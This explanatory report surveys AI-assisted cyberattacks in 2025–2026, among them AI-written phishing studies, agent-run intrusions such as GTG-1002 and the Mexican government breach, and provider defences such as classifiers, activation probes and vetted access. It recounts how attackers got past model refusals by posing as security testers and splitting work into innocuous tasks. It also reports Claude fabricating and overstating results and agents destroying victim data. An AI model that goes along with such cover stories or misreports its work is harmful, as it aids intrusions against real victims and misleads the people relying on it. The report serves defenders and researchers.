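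In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) offer another possible explanation. They showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail about their jobs, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that a participant chose "open the link" rose by 28%. Wrong, vague or out-of-place details had the opposite effect and made people suspicious. Participants knew every message was fake and only said what they would do, so the survey is better evidence of what makes a message believable than of how people would behave. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relied on ratings and found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails that seemed more personal or came from a more credible sender.

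The human researcher in the university trial still did much better than the software. The 24.2% rate comes from only 99 emails, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a separate trial with about 9,000 people at another university, in which AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals. Those emails appeared to come from inside the university and were not tailored to individuals.

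AI's clearest advantage is that it saves time and money. The 100 handwritten emails took nearly 12 hours, or about seven minutes each, while the software needed about 45 seconds and three cents per email. In its summary *AI Goes Phishing*, BIFOLD, the institute behind the trial, expects higher click rates from more powerful models and from people without recent training. This is plausible, since the small models in the trial were far weaker than those attackers can now rent, and the university had warned its staff to expect phishing.

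### Does a click mean harm?

In these trials, a click led to a harmless page. In a real attack, the victim usually has to do something more, such as enter a password, open a file or approve a device, and some people will stop there. Click rates therefore tend to overstate how many people an attacker would compromise through a link. They also don't measure frauds that need no link, such as those that rely on a false invoice or a long conversation.

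An attacker may need only one victim, however. Suppose an embassy has 20 staff who each decide independently whether to click. A 4% click rate gives the attacker a 56% chance of at least one click, and a 10% rate gives an 88% chance. In an organisation with thousands of employees, somebody will almost certainly click even on a generic email. Personalisation therefore makes the most difference when an attacker has few possible targets, as an espionage group often does.

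### What can mail and login systems still detect?

Poor grammar and awkward phrasing used to give many phishing emails away. Google Threat Intelligence Group observes that attackers can now largely avoid these signs, even in a language they do not speak. Heiding and Lermen argue that a message's content generally cannot reveal its purpose, because an honest message and a malicious one can be identical.

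Detectors that read an email's content have had widely varying results in tests. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether emails were suspicious. It caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to establish that the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate emails flagged) is low. A detector with a false-positive rate of 15% would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. At that rate, an office that received 1,000 legitimate emails a day would have about 150 false alarms a day.

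The university's commercial mail filter, by contrast, flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in the trial by Czybik and colleagues. The university had set the filter to let mail from the trial's server through for the click measurements, so the click rates don't account for filtering, but the filter's poor result suggests that most of the messages would have arrived anyway. Attackers can also test their wording against a detector before sending an email. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites research in which neither ordinary mail filters nor AI detectors protected well enough against phishing emails that AI agents had rephrased.

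Mail systems can also check the sender. Domain authentication lets the receiving system confirm that a message came from a server approved by the domain's owner. This prevents an attacker from forging a bank's address, but an attacker who registers a similar-looking domain can authenticate that one. The domain's history is more useful in that case, because a domain registered last week that has never exchanged mail with the organisation deserves more suspicion than a supplier's domain with years of correspondence. Agents like those of GTG-20006 can register new domains quickly, but those domains will have no history with the organisation. A message from a supplier's hijacked account has valid authentication and a genuine history, so both checks would miss it.

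Every personalised email in the university trial had different wording, but the software chose from a limited set of invented senders and domains. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have used the sender names as a reliable signal. Defenders have to discover such a pattern before they can block it, and they often do so through a recipient's report. Personalisation may make discovery harder. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants who did not intend to click were less likely to report the more detailed messages and more likely to delete them.

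Login systems can still protect an account after a phishing email has deceived its owner. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, use a cryptographic exchange that works only with the genuine site. A fake page therefore gets nothing it can reuse, however well an agent wrote the email. Ordinary one-time codes are weaker, because a victim can type one into a fake page and the attacker can pass it on before it expires. Czybik and colleagues recommend multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, for all critical services. Their trial and the others described here stopped at the click or earlier, so they don't show how many account takeovers any of these methods would have prevented.

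GTG-20006's main technique gets around even phishing-resistant login, because the victim signs in at the genuine site and then approves the wrong device. An organisation can switch off device code sign-in for staff who do not need it. Where it is needed, defenders can look for a new device joining an account from an unfamiliar place, or a mailbox export far larger than the user's normal activity. GTG-20006 also automatically registered its own devices with victims' organisations to keep its access. Resetting a victim's password may therefore not be enough, and administrators also need to remove unfamiliar devices and cancel existing sessions.

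## How have attackers used agents to carry out intrusions on command?

Attackers can get into an organisation with a stolen password or a wrongly approved device, like those GTG-20006 got by phishing, or by exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. Most of an intrusion comes afterwards. The attacker has to find out what systems the organisation runs, collect credentials that open more of them, find the valuable data and copy it out.

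Skilled people used to carry out most of an intrusion by hand, using separate programs to scan networks, test passwords or search databases. Agents can now run the same programs. In the intrusions investigators have described, a person typically names the targets and reviews the results, while agents carry out most of the stages in between. The cases differ in how often the person steps in and how far outsiders can verify the investigators' account.

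### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

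The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it through MCP to security tools. Most of these tools were ordinary open-source programs that professional security testers use, and the group mainly worked on joining them together. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several Claude agents, which worked on multiple targets at once. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

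| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a campaign | Very little | Chose the target and gave Claude a cover story |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses | Almost nothing |
| Breaking in | Prepared and tested a way in, then used it | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to sensitive systems |
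| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up each stage | Used the notes to resume work or hand it to colleagues |

The operator spent little time on approvals. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, break in and look around, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the task.

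Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. Companies do hire testers to break into their own systems, and the technical steps are the same with or without the owner's consent. The framework also gave the agents small tasks that each looked legitimate, which hid the wider purpose. The deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

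Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result it claimed. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but has not given an exact number. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

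### How autonomous was it?

The 80 to 90% figure comes from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests to Claude. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests at a rate of several per second, which is too fast for a person typing each command. Anthropic's first public summary gave the rate as thousands per second, but the company soon corrected it.

The speed of the requests is weaker evidence of who was making the decisions, because ordinary software can also send requests quickly. Anthropic writes that the framework's own logic tracked each attack and managed the move from one stage to the next. Some of the automation was therefore conventional code that people had written beforehand, and the estimate does not separate this from the choices Claude made during the attacks.

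The percentage also depends on what counts as work. In the two timed examples, people supplied about 1% to 14% of the hours, whereas Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. Both measures give little weight to a two-minute decision to attack a ministry, although nothing further would have happened without it. Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so it may have missed time people spent building the framework or checking false results.

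Several outside researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to perform so well when everyone else struggled with refusals and nonsense. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, saw nothing new in what the attackers had done. Critics compared the framework to older hacking toolkits, which also automate a lot of work, and pointed to the small number of successes among about 30 targets. The objection about the number of successes is hard to assess without knowing how often human teams succeed against similar organisations.

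Researchers also complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses or file fingerprints that other defenders can look for in their own logs. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic published none, that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for this reason, and that only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the activity. Anthropic shared information with the affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, but none of them has published anything that would let others check Anthropic's account.

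Later publications have added detail but no independent first-hand account. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, now has an entry for the campaign, but its list of techniques comes from Anthropic's report. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who all work on the subject at Anthropic, wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

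The company's account of a large and heavily automated operation is credible, partly because the company admits failures that it would have left out of a sales pitch. The exact percentage is much less reliable. Investigators have since recovered records of similar attacks from the attackers' own servers, which weakens Tentler's broader doubt that models could do this sort of work at all.

### The Mexican government breach

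Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of commercial AI models. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, investigated the case. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported Gambit's first findings in February, including the theft of a large amount of tax and voter information. The attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft.

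Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent but eventually complied, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved.

Gambit held back its full technical report until 10 April to give the agencies more time to respond. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* names the tools as Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and puts the number of stolen citizen records in the hundreds of millions. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of them must appear in more than one record.

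This case has evidence of a kind that GTG-1002 lacked. The researchers recovered material from servers the attacker controlled, so they did not have to infer the model's share of the work from the speed of its requests. Check Point Research reports that the attacker's 1,088 prompts led AI to carry out 5,317 commands in 34 sessions.

Check Point Research sees a similar architecture in the two operations, but judging by the totals, the Mexican attacker seems to have been much more involved than GTG-1002's operators. The attacker sent an average of 32 prompts per session, with about five commands for every prompt. Some of those prompts may have only given permission to continue, and the agent could have worked alone for long stretches. Still, the attacker seems to have worked closely with the agent, and this was enough for one person to get into nine agencies.

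Attackers with little skill have also used agents to carry out intrusions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported in June that a beginner had breached 14 companies while Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did the technical work. The beginner left some large security holes in his own operation, so the agents had evidently not made him good at avoiding investigators.

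### Thousands of credentials in six hours

Agents also let attackers finish before defenders react. *From Prompting to Autonomy*, a Google Threat Intelligence Group report of 8 September 2026, describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which a criminal stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then assembled a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The instructions were playbooks for scanning other organisations' systems and collecting credentials from them. The agents fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

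ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* explains that the six hours covered planning, building and running the campaign. They do not seem to include the original break-in. The credentials belonged to third parties, so the organisation whose cloud systems the attacker used was only one of the victims. Google counted credentials rather than organisations, and a single badly protected server can hold many credentials. A stolen credential may also be out of date, or its owner may cancel it before anyone uses it.

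John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to" (quoted in The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). A security team that reviews its alerts each morning could miss an entire operation like this. The team's main remaining option would be to cancel the stolen credentials before the attacker sold or used them.

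### Online retailers at $25 each

Gambit's second large case of 2026 involved less human supervision and many more victims than its first. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a criminal campaign that began in July and was still running when Gambit published its interim findings on 22 September. Gambit had recovered the server the attacker used to run the campaign. Three open-source harnesses (agent scaffolding) carried out almost the whole attack with very little human attention. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the models as Claude and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM.

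Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker started 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. Gaining access usually took less than a day and often only a few hours. During the wider campaign, the attacker gained what Gambit describes only as "some level of access" to the assets of companies including a large American airline, a Fortune 500 hospitality company and an industrial supplier. The attacker also put card-stealing code on five companies' websites.

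Each target cost the attacker about $25. If all 105 projects cost that much and each had a different target, the six days cost about $2,600, or just under $100 per company compromised, not counting the work of building the system. At that price, an attacker can afford to fail most of the time and can go after companies that no skilled criminal would have spent a week on.

The known losses varied widely between victims. Two companies together lost at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records. In at least one other breach, the agents destroyed the victim's data by running a clean-up procedure from the playbook, with no obvious benefit to the attacker. A person running the procedure by hand might have noticed that it would destroy the data.

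Gambit has stronger evidence for the card records and the website code than for the total of 27. It found stolen data and attack tools on the server, and it confirmed some of the card-stealing code on live websites or in the records of services that scan the web. It also relied on logs and on the agents' claims of success. Claude invented results in the GTG-1002 operation, so an agent's report that it has compromised a company needs checking.

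### Can an attack run with nobody involved?

Google Threat Intelligence Group said in its September report that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. It had seen one alleged Chinese espionage group use Gemini to design a system for automating the early stages of an intrusion, but the group never got beyond trying to build it. The six-hour theft did not count as fully autonomous either, presumably because a person had broken into the cloud systems and started the agents.

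Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which describes what its analysts believe to be the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", used several agents to watch for security updates to widely used software. When a developer fixed a flaw, the agents worked out what it was and automatically exploited it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

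Nobody had to approve the attack, as GTG-1002's operators had, or write a stream of prompts, as the Mexican attacker had. But people built the system, and its configuration file showed the user where to enter the keys for the AI services. The claim is that no person took part in any stage of the intrusion itself. A person may still have decided to start the system and chosen what to do with the stolen data.

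Anthropic had also claimed that GTG-1002 was the first cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The two claims are compatible if "largely" allows for the human approvals. Gambit's retail campaign falls somewhere between the two, as Sela calls it "almost entirely unattended". These are differences of degree, and an investigator most needs to know which decisions a person still made.

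The new system gives up stealth for speed and leaves a lot of evidence behind. AI-written attacks also still fail often. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. But attackers lose little when an attempt fails, so a high failure rate may not protect a website that is slow to install updates.

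Google also reported that attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August, compared with 11 a month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to this rise, but the monthly counts don't show how many of the flaws agents found or used.

### SesameOp, in which the AI service carried messages

Intruders can use an AI service without using an agent. In November 2025 Microsoft described SesameOp, a backdoor that its incident responders had discovered that July. A backdoor is hidden software that lets an intruder keep control of a system. The intruders had been inside the victim's network for several months.

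Malware usually has to fetch its commands from outside the victim's machine, so defenders look for connections to unfamiliar servers. The SesameOp malware instead used OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers use to build assistants into their own products. The intruders left encrypted commands there, and the malware collected them, ran them on the victim's machine and returned the encrypted results the same way.

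The attackers used OpenAI's interface only to pass messages, which a file-sharing service could also have done. No model planned the intrusion or chose any of its steps. OpenAI found that the account had made only a limited number of calls to the interface and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models, and it disabled the account and its key. Microsoft regarded the method as a misuse of the interface's normal functions and saw no flaw for OpenAI to fix.

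The SesameOp case has more in common with living off the land than with GTG-1002, because the intruders hid their messages in traffic to a service that many companies use every day. Investigators also need different evidence. In an agent-run intrusion, the provider's logs may contain the attacker's instructions in readable form and the model's reasoning about them. For SesameOp, the logs would have held encrypted text that an investigator would have needed the malware to interpret.

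### What do attackers usually ask for?

Companies publish their most striking cases, which are unlikely to be typical. Guru and colleagues give a broader picture by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

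| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware or other capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving between systems inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for an attack, and 560 of the 832 had it work on malware. Only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered, the sort of work GTG-1002 delegated almost entirely to Claude. Although 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, that is weak evidence of agent-run intrusions, since an attacker can use a coding agent just to write code.

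The number of techniques an account used was not a good measure of its risk either. The median account used 16 and GTG-1002 used 30, but several accounts that Anthropic considered low risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its framework linked the techniques and let Claude carry them out one after another. MITRE's catalogue has no category for this, so a defender who only listed the techniques would miss the most important feature of the attack.

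Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. The average score was 46.8, and GTG-1002 scored 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Over the same period, attackers asked for less help with phishing and developing tools, and more help with tasks that suggest they were already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts.

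Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and an account can score well above zero for working malware with no known victim. The 54 accounts used to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, and the researchers present such movement as the strongest marker of high risk. But part of that link probably comes from how the score is defined, since it takes account of the model's contribution and the potential impact, which will tend to be higher when people use a model inside a victim's network.

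Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, which fits the case of the beginner who breached 14 companies. But Anthropic had to judge skill from what people did with Claude, so a capable attacker who writes short, lazy prompts could easily look like a novice.

The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose techniques it knew in enough detail to classify. It probably leaves out careful attackers and those who avoid commercial providers altogether. Google suspects a Chinese-linked group called UNC6508 of avoiding them by running freely available models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The retail campaign used three families of models, and Anthropic's records would cover only the work done by Claude.

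These gaps could make the 6.5% figure too high or too low. Live intrusions may attract more attention from Anthropic's investigators than malware writing does, which would make them look more common than they are. But an attacker may also use Claude to write tools, then switch to a private model or work by hand once inside a network. The study also ended in March 2026, before the six-hour theft, the retail campaign and Google's fully automated attack.

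## What can the company that hosts the model see?

Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic found the 832 accounts in its study through automated safeguards and its own investigators. A provider is well placed to notice agent misuse because everything a hosted model reads and writes passes through its systems. It may be able to follow much of an intrusion while it is happening, but the intrusion is hard to find among the requests of all its other customers.

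Automated systems do most of the screening for misuse. Some check individual exchanges, and others look for patterns across conversations or accounts. People then investigate the most worrying cases.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier here is a separate AI model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and judges whether they break a rule. Anthropic makes its classifiers by prompting or training versions of Claude, according to *Building safeguards for Claude*. It runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 and 5.1 models, and may pass a blocked request to a less capable Claude model to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes similar automated monitors for suspicious cyber activity.

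The best published error rates come from classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are only a rough guide to how classifiers would perform against hacking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a pair of classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. On 5,000 real conversations, the pair raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

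Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers could get past this design because neither classifier judged the answer together with the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. To save compute, they then added a first check that needs less of it, and ran the full classifier only on what this check flagged. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations instead of its text.

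| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses testers found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer (older design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
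| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Anthropic tested the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. Some of the marked queries may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate may be lower than 0.05%. At these rates, a provider with ten million queries a day would run about 550,000 second checks and refuse about 5,000 queries.

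The new design accounts for only a small part of the drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computation is much clearer. Testers found too few weaknesses in the three newer designs to show which is the most secure.

Anthropic deliberately sets its hacking classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". In June 2026, it learned that researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company does not give a rate for these false alarms, and the result for one known technique does not show how well the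 classifier would block a new one. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, so an attacker blocked from using Fable 5 for this could have used one of them instead.

### Probes inside the model

Checking every step of an agent's work with a second language model is slow and expensive. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost of a query. Probes avoid most of this delay and expense because they reuse calculations the main model has already done.

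A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as long lists of numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

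The probe has to give a score before the model finishes its answer, but each training example has only one label, for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with the same words as a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could score a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to stop a single odd word from raising an alarm. The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, and together they caught more attacks than either alone.

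Google and OpenAI have developed probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) says that probes often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. Probes do worse on long inputs, which matters for agents because their sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The most detailed figures on hacking come from Reflection AI, which makes the model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of agent sessions. The probe keeps a running memory of the session, so each score also reflects earlier messages. The researchers wanted the score to rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refused, and rise again if the model later gave in.

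At one setting, the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions in the main test and 5.4% of harmless ones. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but even that rate would produce many false alarms. If one in every 10,000 sessions were malicious, then in a million sessions the probe would catch about 94 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 5,600 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 60 would be real.

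The probe reduced the model's output by 0.6% when 64 people were using the model at once, but the probe had its own graphics processor, separate from the four that ran Beam. When it shared one of those four, the loss was 4.8%. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because a probe needs the model's activations and a firm that rents a model receives only its text.

### Patterns across conversations

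A classifier or probe that judges one session at a time cannot detect that fifty sessions belong to the same campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes two techniques for analysing many conversations together. Clio summarises conversations and groups similar ones. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic's intelligence team used both to search large volumes of conversation for misuse that its standard detection had missed.

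This approach suits operations like GTG-1002, which gave each Claude agent a small job that looked legitimate. An investigator can learn very little from one request to test a password, but a summary of several hundred such requests could show that somebody was working through one ministry's network. Guru and colleagues add that Anthropic is developing signals for behaviour that MITRE's catalogue does not cover, such as long autonomous runs and the use of attack tools through MCP.

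The provider also has evidence that two sessions are connected when an attacker's agent saves notes in one and loads them into the model's input in the other. Anthropic investigated GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations. The group's agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that the next session could carry on from the last.

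### Which accounts belong together?

Banning one account achieves little if its owner has many others. Anthropic uses account metadata and signs of irregular activity to find networks of accounts, and tries to attribute each network to one organisation instead of banning its accounts one by one. Shared payment details, network addresses or tools can link accounts that look independent.

The clearest figures concern companies that used Claude's answers to train rival models. This is a different kind of misuse, but investigating it also involves linking accounts. Anthropic attributes one network of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba. The accounts relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections that appeared to come from private homes. After Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts.

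Details shared across accounts can also mislead, because many customers buy access through the same resellers. Some of the accounts in that case also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A network address that appears on a thousand accounts may identify the reseller but not who wrote the requests.

Stolen API keys cause a different problem, because whoever uses a key appears to be its owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, who ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. In another case, criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A sudden change in what the account does, such as a shop's customer-service software starting to scan foreign networks, may be the best sign that somebody else has the key.

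### Investigation, bans and warnings

Human investigators take over when the automated evidence is strong enough or when someone outside the company supplies a lead. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as starting points for investigations. Investigators work out what the user was doing and how, then identify the user if the evidence allows. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the classifiers and share some of their findings.

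Outside leads can be very important for detecting misuse. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting also independently confirmed who was involved.

A ban stops an attacker from using that account, but it does not recover stolen files or lock the attacker out of a victim's network, so it is important to warn victims too. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic contacted victims, the authorities and industry partners. It also told other AI companies about the dating-app studio GTG-15001, which had used their models too, and gave Apple and Google details that could help them find the studio's apps in their stores.

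Anthropic has also become more open with indicators of compromise. It published none for GTG-1002, but its September 2026 report includes network addresses and domains for several groups. These go out of date if attackers change servers, but they let outsiders check at least part of Anthropic's account.

### Why does one request settle so little?

OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might want to fix the flaws or exploit them, and the code might belong to somebody else. The model would do much the same work in each case.

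Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving between systems | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
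| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying malware | Allow |

Penetration testers, who are hired to test an organisation's security, spend much of their time on high-risk dual-use work. Anthropic writes that they differ from intruders in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Even the prohibited category includes work that defenders regularly do, such as testing whether an attacker could evade a security product.

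The same person can also report security flaws and carry out attacks. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Anthropic gives the amounts as $2,000 and $5,000. A provider that saw only the bounty reports would have had good reason to think the user was honest.

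More context usually helps a provider tell attackers from legitimate researchers. GTG-10007 looked for unknown flaws in security products in its own laboratory, as many legitimate researchers do, and two of its members were computing students. But the group also tried to exploit network appliances belonging to governments around the world, which made the purpose of its research much clearer. A provider can check who owns a target, how many unrelated organisations an account has worked on, and whether the agent copies out data. These checks can help distinguish an agent that tests one company's website for a week and writes a report from one that attacks thirty companies and takes their customer records.

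The user supplies some of the context and may lie about it, as GTG-1002's operators did when they posed as security testers. Attackers can also split a job across accounts or providers, as in the campaign against online retailers. Each provider may then see only unconnected technical tasks.

### Vetted access for security professionals

If a provider cannot tell from a request whether its author is a tester or an intruder, it can check the author in advance. OpenAI began doing so in February 2026 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme started with automated identity checks and later added more levels of access for people who could prove they worked in cyber defence. In April, OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI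 opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply for it with a government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation do penetration testing and exploit development, and the organisation has to show evidence such as a testing accreditation. Specialized Access is for at most 25 people testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic prohibits extortion, the mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent at every level.

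These checks help honest testers, whom the classifiers would otherwise block, and give the provider a real name to investigate if something goes wrong. They also make vetted accounts more valuable to steal. Anthropic has seen attackers try to reach restricted models through trusted-access schemes, AI vendors and evaluators. This may be why it requires strong login security and has members replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

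Vetting cannot establish whether a particular job is legitimate. An in-house testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic approves the team and its kind of work, not specific targets. A verified tester could still attack a company that never agreed to be tested. The provider has to keep monitoring vetted accounts, though it can concentrate on whether they stay within their permitted work.

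The checks also exclude some honest people. Independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access because only organisations can apply. Small testing firms without a recognised accreditation need at least two certified testers and a business registration that is a year old.

### What happens outside the provider's view?

Anthropic writes that it cannot see influence operations once they go live, and relies on public research and other platforms' data to find out what happened next. It can follow an intrusion further because the agent's tools send their results back to the model. But the attacker can copy files with ordinary software, or sell them a month later, without any of that passing through Claude.

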